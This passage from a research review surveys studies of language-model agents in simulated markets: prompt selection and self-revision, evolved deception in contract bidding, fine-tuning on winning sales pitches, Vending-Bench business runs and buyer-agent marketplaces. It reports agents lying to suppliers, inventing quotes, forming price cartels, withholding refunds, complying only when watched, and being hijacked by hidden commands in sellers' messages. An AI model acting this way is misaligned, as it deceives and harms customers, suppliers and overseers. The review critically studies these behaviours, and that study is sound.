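This is good evidence that penalties change behavior more than a prohibition does, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far each firm specialized and how concentrated sales were. The program that imposed the penalties checked for both, and for firms changing their output in step or producing nearly equal amounts. Firms that learned to keep specialization and concentration low would look competitive whatever they charged. Some of the improvement may also come from better feedback, because firms subject to penalties received a notice every round describing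 their status and how to recover, while the ban was a fixed text. Profits fell too, but the fines account for part of that.

Both studies used off-the-shelf models and adapted them only through prompts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using warnings and fines as a training signal, which nobody has tried in these markets. Such training could teach a model to compete, or to divide a market in ways that the program doesn't measure. Researchers could test which it had learned by forcing a price cut or an increase in output.

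## What competition selects for when agents are copied or rewrite their own instructions

Market success can change how agents behave without any reinforcement learning. A company with a hundred sales agents might copy the instructions of its best-performing agents and shut down the worst performers. An agent that loses a contract might rewrite its own instructions, and a developer might fine-tune a model on the pitches that customers preferred. The table compares these processes with reinforcement learning on market reward.

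| Route | What changes | How success changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | the model's weights | replies that earn more than the baseline become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely |
| Selection | which prompts are in use | successful agents leave varied copies, and failed ones disappear |
| Self-revision | one agent's instructions | the agent reads the result, reasons about it and rewrites its instructions |
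| Fine-tuning on winners | the model's weights | the model imitates replies that won and never trains on those that lost |

*Economy of Minds*, described earlier, combined selection with deliberate correction of failed prompts. Its results therefore don't show what selection does by itself.

### Selection among agents that know nothing about the market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied selection with almost everything else removed. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds, typically multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The agents differ only in their system prompts. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors and asks the same model to rewrite the survivor's prompt "with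 variation". An agent with the new prompt replaces the bankrupt one.

Every agent starts with 1,000 units and receives 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, the program fines an agent 500 units for each error. In the other, errors carry no fine, but each token of output costs 1 unit. Agents initially lose units at nearly the same rate in both. An agent with the initial accuracy of 37% loses an average of 215 units a round in the first market, and one that writes the initial 309 tokens loses 209 in the second. Either goes bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent needs 80% accuracy in the first market or replies of at most 100 tokens in the second.

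A third condition has no payments. The program removes two agents at random each round and replaces them with varied copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

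The control matters because rewriting may itself change the instructions in consistent ways, such as by adding advice to work carefully. Accuracy in the control rose by 29 percentage points, half as much as under the fines. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but with only ten runs it is too large to dismiss. It probably overstates how much rewriting alone contributed under the fines, because the control replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines replaced an average of 0.74. The fall in accuracy to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy rose in the control.

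The second market did not reward accuracy. Accuracy fell there because it and token use are *correlated traits*, meaning they change together through a common cause. The model's separate reasoning mode was switched off, so it could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps in its reply. When a prompt suppressed the steps, the model had to guess. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the control, so it comes from the model and not from the market. By the last rounds, prompts in the second market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of its ten runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder.

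No agent had to scheme for this to happen. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the payment rule. The agents also got no feedback on whether their answers were right and had no memory of earlier rounds. Each agent followed its prompt, and the program kept the prompts that happened to be cheap. A search of the agents' reasoning would find no bad intentions, even though nine out of ten answers were wrong.

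The collapse depends on a buyer who pays for wrong answers. If the program had both charged for tokens and fined errors, selection would have favored the accurate agent. With the final averages above, an agent from the accurate population would have lost 373 units a round, and one from the silent population 510. Any fine above about 340 units would have this effect, though an intermediate prompt might do better than either. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such mixed markets but did not run one. They expect the problem to be most serious where buyers can't or don't check answers.

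Researchers disagree about how soon selection could become dangerous outside the laboratory. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a serious threat but thinks some biologists overstate how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions. They distinguish "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable criteria for when a system has become able to evolve. The arithmetic market is a breeder setting, because the researchers' program did all the copying and removing of agents. It is good evidence of how fast an unwanted trait can spread once somebody has built such a program, but little evidence of whether agents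 would spread without one.

### Selection among agents that know the rules

Agents received much more information in an older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), in which 12 agents played a donor game over ten generations. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, half the agents can give some of their units to a partner, who receives twice the amount. No two agents meet twice, so giving benefits the donor only if it affects how later partners behave. Donors therefore see what their partner gave last time, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survives, and six new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

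Average wealth increased over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then crashed. Even Claude's agents became more cooperative in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50–54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This suggests that cooperation spreads only if the first generation is generous enough, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

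Giving makes the donor poorer, so selection favors generous agents only if others give less to stingy ones. In Claude's best run, selection favored more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes had no control without selection, so the models' own tendencies when writing strategies could explain much of the change. The agents were also told to maximize their wealth and that only the richer half would survive. They could therefore choose a strategy for its advantages, which was impossible in the arithmetic market.

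In another version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of their partner's. Claude's agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters but became richer on average than without the option. The threat alone may have caused the gain, or the difference may be due to chance. Gemini's agents used the option in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

A newer study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), separates selection from the agents' own decisions. Zúñiga Bolívar asked four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had the models turn them into programs, as Willis and colleagues did. The strategies then competed in a Moran process, which at each step copies one of 12 players, with probability proportional to its score, and removes another at random.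 *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that this process has no decision step, so a strategy spreads because it scores well, not because a player chose it.

When the population began with four players of each attitude, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. The aggressive attitude took over in 2–27% of runs, mainly because the cooperative strategies retaliated. With GPT-5.4 Mini and a plain prompt, for instance, aggressive strategies averaged 1.08 points a round against cooperative ones, while cooperative strategies averaged 3 against each other.

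The results were much worse when eight of the 12 players began as aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The aggressive attitude then took over in 52–77% of runs. If all three attitudes scored equally well, it would take over in 67%, its initial share of the population. Random errors therefore seem to have removed most of cooperation's advantage without giving aggression much of one.

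GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, although GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game. The games differ, but a company's older models may be a poor guide to how its newer ones behave.

### Deception after one revision

An agent that rewrites its own instructions can reason about why it won or lost, so it can choose to become dishonest. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 50 bidding scenarios. Two agents, each with a private profile of its costs and abilities, compete for a contract, and the client sees only what they write. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most \$5,000, and neither bidder can honestly promise both. The junior developer would charge \$3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior developer needs only 10 days but charges at least \$6,500.

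GPT-4o plays the client and also audits the bidders by comparing their statements with their private profiles. After a session, one bidder reads the result and the client's feedback, reflects on its strategy and rewrites its instructions. The other bidder doesn't revise anything. The table shows the results when the prompt neither allowed nor prohibited deception.

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Share of sessions with a false claim | Share of turns with a false claim |
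|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Grok 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.40 → 0.60 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously under competition as "an evolutionarily stable strategy", but their bidders made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, much as off-the-shelf models made false announcements in the war game described earlier. Revision only made deception more frequent. Each agent also revised itself only once, so the experiment can't show whether deception would keep increasing, level off or decline over many revisions.

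The win rates are difficult to interpret. Under the rules, the client picks a winner in every session, so two equally good bidders should each win about half the time. But the "before" figures match those from a test with one proposal per bidder, in which the two won 6% and 4% of sessions with GPT-5. That leaves 90% of sessions without a winner, and Ying and colleagues do not explain why. If the client did choose a winner every time after the revision, a win rate of 0.48 would mean only that the revised agent did about as well as its unrevised rival. The two measures of deception are also inconsistent, since they should be equal with a single turn per session but are 0.94 and 0.64 for GPT-5.

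The client's instructions also encourage false promises. GPT-4o, as the client, must consider whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, and the simulation ends before anyone has to do the work. A bidder therefore loses nothing by promising the impossible unless its proposal sounds untrustworthy.

Using one model as both client and auditor probably didn't distort the count of false claims much. Two human experts checked 50 sessions and mostly agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. They also agreed with 96% of the client's choices, but they based those judgments on the same unverified proposals. A revised bidder may still have learned what appeals to GPT-4o in particular, and other clients might respond differently.

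The bidders seem to have lied deliberately. In a smaller test, where the prompt allowed deception, Gemini's reflections showed a decision to deceive in 80% of turns. Agents that revised themselves without guidance could also identify all of their own false statements afterwards.

### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone uses it. Let $E(S,T)$ be the average payoff of strategy $S$ against strategy $T$. Then $S$ is stable if, for every alternative $T$,

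$$E(S,S) > E(T,S), \quad \text{or} \quad E(S,S) = E(T,S) \ \text{and} \ E(S,T) > E(T,T).$$

Two bidders with the same strategy each win half of their contests against each other on average. Deception is therefore stable against honesty only if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests with deceptive ones. Researchers could test this by placing a few honest bidders in a mostly deceptive population and seeing whether honesty spreads. Ying and colleagues used one agent that revised itself and a rival that did not, rather than a population.

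Their closest evidence doesn't favor stability. In ten scenarios, they told some agents to win by being the best option and not to lie. Gemini then won every contest, even though the prompt allowed both bidders to deceive. It made false claims in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% when it revised itself without guidance. But the guided agents still made false claims, so the experiment didn't test an honest strategy. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from roughly 3.7 without guidance, and concentrated them in fewer turns.

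Ying and colleagues also tested each strategy in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with strategies they had developed when told to deceive, while Qwen won 67% with its honesty-guided strategy. One would expect this when the client can't check claims, because a deceptive bidder can promise to meet every requirement of any contract, while an honest one can offer only its real strengths. A client that inspected past work or paid only on delivery might reward different strategies.

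Revision may also weaken safety when there is no competitor. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. *SEABench* (2026) tests for similar changes in agents that adapt to ordinary tasks and user feedback. The bidding experiment lacked a control like Pilgrim and colleagues', but researchers could add one by telling agents at random that they had won or lost. If those agents became equally deceptive, the client's choices could not be the cause.

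### Fine-tuning on winning messages

Of the three routes, fine-tuning on winners is the closest to reinforcement learning. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used it to train a Qwen and a Llama model, each with 8 billion weights, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Each model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers, each with a short biography, who each chose a pitch. The model then trained on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. This resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, except that the model trains on a fixed set of replies rather than sampling new ones as it improves.

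In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The table shows this method's results on new products, candidates and news stories. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and harm | Model | Win rate against the original | Share of texts with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misleading claims | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
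| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, invented figures | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, invented figures | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Harm increased in five of the six rows, although the prompts told the models to stay faithful to their sources. El and Zou summarize their results more dramatically, reporting that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales figures come from two training methods, and the election figures from two models. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The percentages are also relative to low starting rates, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about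 three more misleading pitches out of 1,024.

Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, Llama's win rate would have risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9. Unless the grader missed many misleading claims, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. False claims may therefore be a correlated trait, like the wrong answers in the arithmetic market. If so, developers might be able to remove them without losing much of the gain in sales.

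Some of the harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and other demographics instead of biographies, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior, which had risen by 22% with the biographies, fell by 6%. The grader checked for disinformation only by looking for numbers that didn't appear in the source, so it would have missed a false statement without numbers.

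Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is very close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. The participants didn't know which claims were false, and the test didn't measure whether false claims made a pitch more convincing.

Training that favors a company doesn't always make a model lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which a customer-service agent first has to show that it knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund, so a later false denial can't be due to ignorance. The agent then gets a business reason to refuse. In a few small training experiments, rewards that favored the company did not significantly increase lying, while training toward honesty reduced it. Training on examples graded for deception did not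 clearly change how often models lied when they had an incentive, but in conversations without one, the lies they still told were more likely to succeed.

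## Off-the-shelf models running competing businesses

The bidders in Ying and colleagues' contests never had to do the work they promised. In a longer simulation, an agent faces the consequences of its decisions, because it must sell what it has bought and deal with suppliers and customers for months. The best-documented example is Vending-Bench 2, in which an off-the-shelf model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs, which built it, publishes excerpts from the models' e-mails and reasoning that include many examples of lying and price-fixing.

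### One machine for one year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine spot in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by e-mail, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, the agent's score is the money in its account at the end of the year, and unsold stock doesn't count.

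Some suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting absurd prices or switching the terms of an offer, and even honest ones bargain hard, so an agent that pays the first price offered will do badly. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports API fees per run of $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. The cost probably explains why there are so few runs. The public leaderboard averages five per model, while the September post gives six.

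In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run their own vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. TechFeed reports that the agents know their rivals are AIs but not which model runs which machine, because they use human pseudonyms. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so a small price cut can win most of the market, much as in *Agent Bazaar*.

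Agents can also complain to "management". In the July 2026 games, every complaint got the same automated reply and nobody acted on any of them, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ended its solo year with an average of $8,018. According to Claude World, it got a 40% discount from one supplier after claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying elsewhere. Claude World also reports that the model invented competitors' quotes. In its review of the year, the model listed unpaid refunds among its successes.

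In the Arena, Opus 4.6 got three rivals, running on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to join a price agreement. Inc. quotes the e-mail, which proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water to avoid "a race to the bottom". Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also steered rivals toward expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, earned more ($10,937) and behaved similarly, but lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's statement that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics. Altman runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

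Opus 4.8 was the first recent Claude model to behave noticeably better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model showed none of its predecessors' deception and did less price-fixing. But in one run, Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price. One would expect such threats from enforced collusion, but only a forced price cut, like those in Tran and Yu's audits, could show whether the model would carry them out.

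Opus 4.8 also earned much less than earlier Opus models, and lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Most of the faults that Andon Labs found have little to do with the model's honesty. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine nearly empty, and it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped. It did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. At the highest setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context window (the text it can take into account at once) and forced it to summarize its own history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget more.

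Fable 5, released in June, returned to lying about competing quotes. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games between Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made every proposal to fix prices but still finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

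Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test), so the evidence for a difference is only moderate. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many e-mails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its e-mails that coordinated prices was also more than twice as high.

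### Broken truces and false quotes

In July, Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 for runs without rivals, although TechRepublic and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) both present this as the result of a competition. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

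The winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, also acted in bad faith. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one game in which all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Undercutting them reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 but could almost triple its profit until they reacted.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Comparing these counts fairly requires knowing how many truces each model made, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. The counts also combine harm to rivals with harm to customers. An agent that breaks a promise to keep prices high deceives its rivals, but its customers pay less than if it had kept the promise, so a cartel member with no broken promises would be worse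 for buyers.

Models in earlier games had formed cartels. By September, Andon Labs had run the newest models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, six times each on their own and then in four Arena games against each other, and none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time.

All three lied to suppliers, however. In one run, Opus 5.5's supplier refused to lower its price of $1.35 for a soda. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals, and wrote in its notes a policy of not telling suppliers when they had shipped an order twice. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods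 it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

A language model can easily misremember a price after months of trading. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is close to the definition of deception used earlier, and stricter than the war game's count of broken announcements, which could include agents that had changed their minds.

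### Whether misconduct pays

The table lists average balances after a solo year, together with the conduct reported for each model in either version of the test.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented quotes, joined cartels and broke truces |
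| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | proposed a price floor and undercut it, paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organized a cartel |
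| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices, never joined a cartel |

GPT-6 Astra earned 39% more than Opus 5 without lying, so a model doesn't need to deceive anyone to do very well in this simulation. The table shows no clear relationship between profit and misconduct. Some models are too close to rank with confidence. Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by only $245, which is within the ±$2,094 margin the leaderboard gives for Opus 5's balance.

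The table can't show whether a particular model would have earned less by being honest, because the models also differ in how well they plan, bargain and remember. Some lies clearly saved money. If a machine sold 20 sodas a day, cutting the cost of each from $1.35 to $1.00 would save about $2,550 over a year, more than a quarter of Opus 5.5's final balance. But an honest agent can also ask several suppliers for quotes and tell the others the lowest real one. According to Andon Labs, the best models find good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers, and they keep working at the same rate all year.

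Withholding refunds, on the other hand, made little difference to the results. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a game, or 1.5% of what Opus 5 had at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying more. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and had no clear penalty, and it was probably right about the penalty.

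A direct test would be to run the same model with the usual prompt and with that prompt plus a rule against false statements, then compare the balances. Each version would need more than five or six runs unless honesty reduced the balance by a large amount.

Later results have changed the ranking but add little on this question, because a high balance could come from honest bargaining or from lies. In mid-November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra second. Claude Fable 5.2, which often suspected it was being tested, came twelfth with $9,628. It placed only small orders, so it got no wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods.

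### From conduct to character

The instructions are one reason to hesitate before reading these transcripts as evidence that some models are greedy or dishonest by disposition. The prompt tells the agent that its main goal is to maximize profit and that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published safety assessments, quotes a stronger prompt from Claude Mythos Preview's Arena games that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. A model that lies under these instructions might not lie for a shopkeeper who asked it to run an honest business.

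The instructions can't fully explain the behavior, though. Nobody told the agents to lie, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 did not lie when told to make money. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude because "ethics and integrity matter more" than short-term gains. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how models differ under the same pressure than of how often any of them would lie without it. Explicit rules might also change the models' behavior a lot. TechRepublic cites a separate test of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behavior of every model tested.

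The lack of penalties also makes the results harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it feared punishment more than it objected to collusion. A model with that motive would behave well only while it expected to be watched. Andon Labs could check this by having management investigate a known share of complaints, say one in ten, and fine offenders. If misconduct fell as the fines rose, the models would be responding to incentives. If it stayed the same, their good conduct would more likely reflect a stable preference.

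The rivals also changed from one comparison to the next. Opus 5 joined cartels in six of six games and Opus 5.5 in none of four, a difference that would occur by chance about once in 200 times if both models were equally likely to join. But Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed price floors itself, and Opus 5.5 did not, so it may have had fewer opportunities to join a cartel. Opus 5.5's thirty private refusals are better evidence that the model itself had changed, because they don't depend on whether its rivals would collude. For a clean comparison, each new model would have to play against the same set of older ones.

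Readers also see only a few of the several thousand messages in each run, and Andon Labs picks the ones that illustrate its findings. The excerpts show convincingly that a model sometimes lies, but not how often. A model that lies in one negotiation in fifty could produce as many striking quotations as one that lies in half of its negotiations. Publishing the share of negotiations that contain a lie would make models much easier to compare.

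A model can have a low average rate of misconduct over thousands of varied situations and still have a high rate in one that rewards lying. This may explain some of the apparent disagreement between these results and the companies' own assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a well-aligned model with a low overall rate of misconduct, and TechFeed notes that Anthropic had called Opus 5 its least deceptive recent model a few days before the Arena results appeared. The rate in situations that reward lying should matter more to a company planning to let a model negotiate with its suppliers.

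Finally, a model may lie because it thinks nobody is real. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs accepts that this awareness often helps models justify what they do, and it cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. But it thinks models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and then look for ways not to think of themselves as bad, so it doesn't regard the misconduct as mere play. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed describes another exchange in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match the others' prices.

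Andon Labs also tried to get Fable 5 to commit insurance fraud, and it refused. If the model had treated everything as a game without victims, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. It could equally have refused because text about insurance fraud nearly always describes it as a crime, while text about business games often treats deals between rivals as clever play. Distinguishing these explanations would require scenarios in which a serious harm is hard to detect and a trivial one is easy to detect.

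### Agents that buy

Customers in Vending-Bench follow formulas, so a seller cannot talk them into a bad purchase. In 2025, Microsoft researchers introduced Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation in which language models act for customers as well as businesses. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a meal with particular dishes, searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, and pays for one of their offers. The experiments used up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The score is how much customers gain from their purchases, so unlike a seller's bank balance, it falls when sellers exploit buyers.

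The best models came close to the highest possible gain when the search tool returned exactly the right businesses. They did worse with realistic search, and tended to do even worse when it returned more options, because most didn't compare more offers. All the models strongly favored the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

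If buyers take the first acceptable offer, a business gains more by answering a second sooner than by cutting its price. In *Agent Bazaar*, the program compared prices for the buyers, but buyers run by language models may see twenty offers and accept the first acceptable one without comparing prices.

The Microsoft researchers also let some businesses cheat with tactics such as claiming false awards, inventing reviews, and hiding commands to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and some small open models sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used hidden commands. These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

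### Economies of paid tasks

Other simulations pay agents for work instead of goods. EcoGym, a set of test environments from 2026, includes a vending business, a freelance worker and an online platform. The freelancer chooses which jobs to take and is scored on income. A run can last a simulated year and involve more than a thousand decisions. None of the eleven models tested was best in all three environments, so a high score in Vending-Bench may be a poor guide to how well a model would manage as a freelancer.

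Unlike the freelancer, agents in a simulated labour market described in a 2025 paper on self-improving agents have to outbid other language models for short jobs. They also build up skills and earn reputations. Employers can't directly observe how able an agent is or how hard it works, so the lemons problem appears again with workers in place of cars. Agents prompted to reason about their own abilities and their competitors adapted better when conditions changed. In some experiments, a few agents quickly took most of the work, and pay fell.

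An agent with no rent to pay can bid almost nothing for a job, so the lowest wage it will accept depends on the costs the designer gives it. Researchers who want to use such a market to forecast human wages would first have to justify those costs.

SimWorld, from 2025, adds distance and time. It simulates a city in a video-game engine, and in one of its tasks language model agents work as couriers that compete for delivery orders and can also cooperate. A courier that bids low for an order across town may lose money on the journey, so it has to plan a route before it can bid sensibly. Low earnings may therefore come from poor navigation rather than poor business sense, and a researcher would need to test the two skills separately to find out. The program can check whether a parcel has arrived, so an agent has little room to lie about its work.

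## Simulated towns with wages, laws and votes

In a simulated town, agents sell their work, employ each other, spend their wages in each other's shops and sometimes make the laws. Researchers can follow money from a customer to an employer to a worker, or watch a group govern itself for weeks. But the more parts a town has, the harder it is to tell which of them caused an outcome.

### Where the tourists' money went

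Regmi and colleagues used their town of 100 agents, set in Pokhara, to test whether extra demand reaches workers. Some agents own businesses and can set prices and wages. The table compares two-week runs with few tourists to two-week runs with many, averaging eight or nine runs for each condition. Amounts are in Nepalese rupees.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
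| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that sold anything (of 762) | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue of each such business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

With twelve times as many tourists, revenue was 4.62 times as high, because more businesses made sales and each sold more. Wages barely changed, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be due to chance.

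Revenue rose by about 1.048 million rupees, almost all of it from tourists, whose spending rose by about 1.046 million. Everyone else's spending stayed at roughly 200,000. In a real town, some of the tourists' money would probably reach workers, who would then spend it.

Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains stay with the owners. But the program does not link revenue to wages or prices, so owners have to think of raising them unprompted. In a run of about 28,000 actions, agents set prices only about 18 times. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not test this. If a one-sentence reminder in the prompt were enough to raise wages, the result would reflect what owners notice more than how they choose to share profits.

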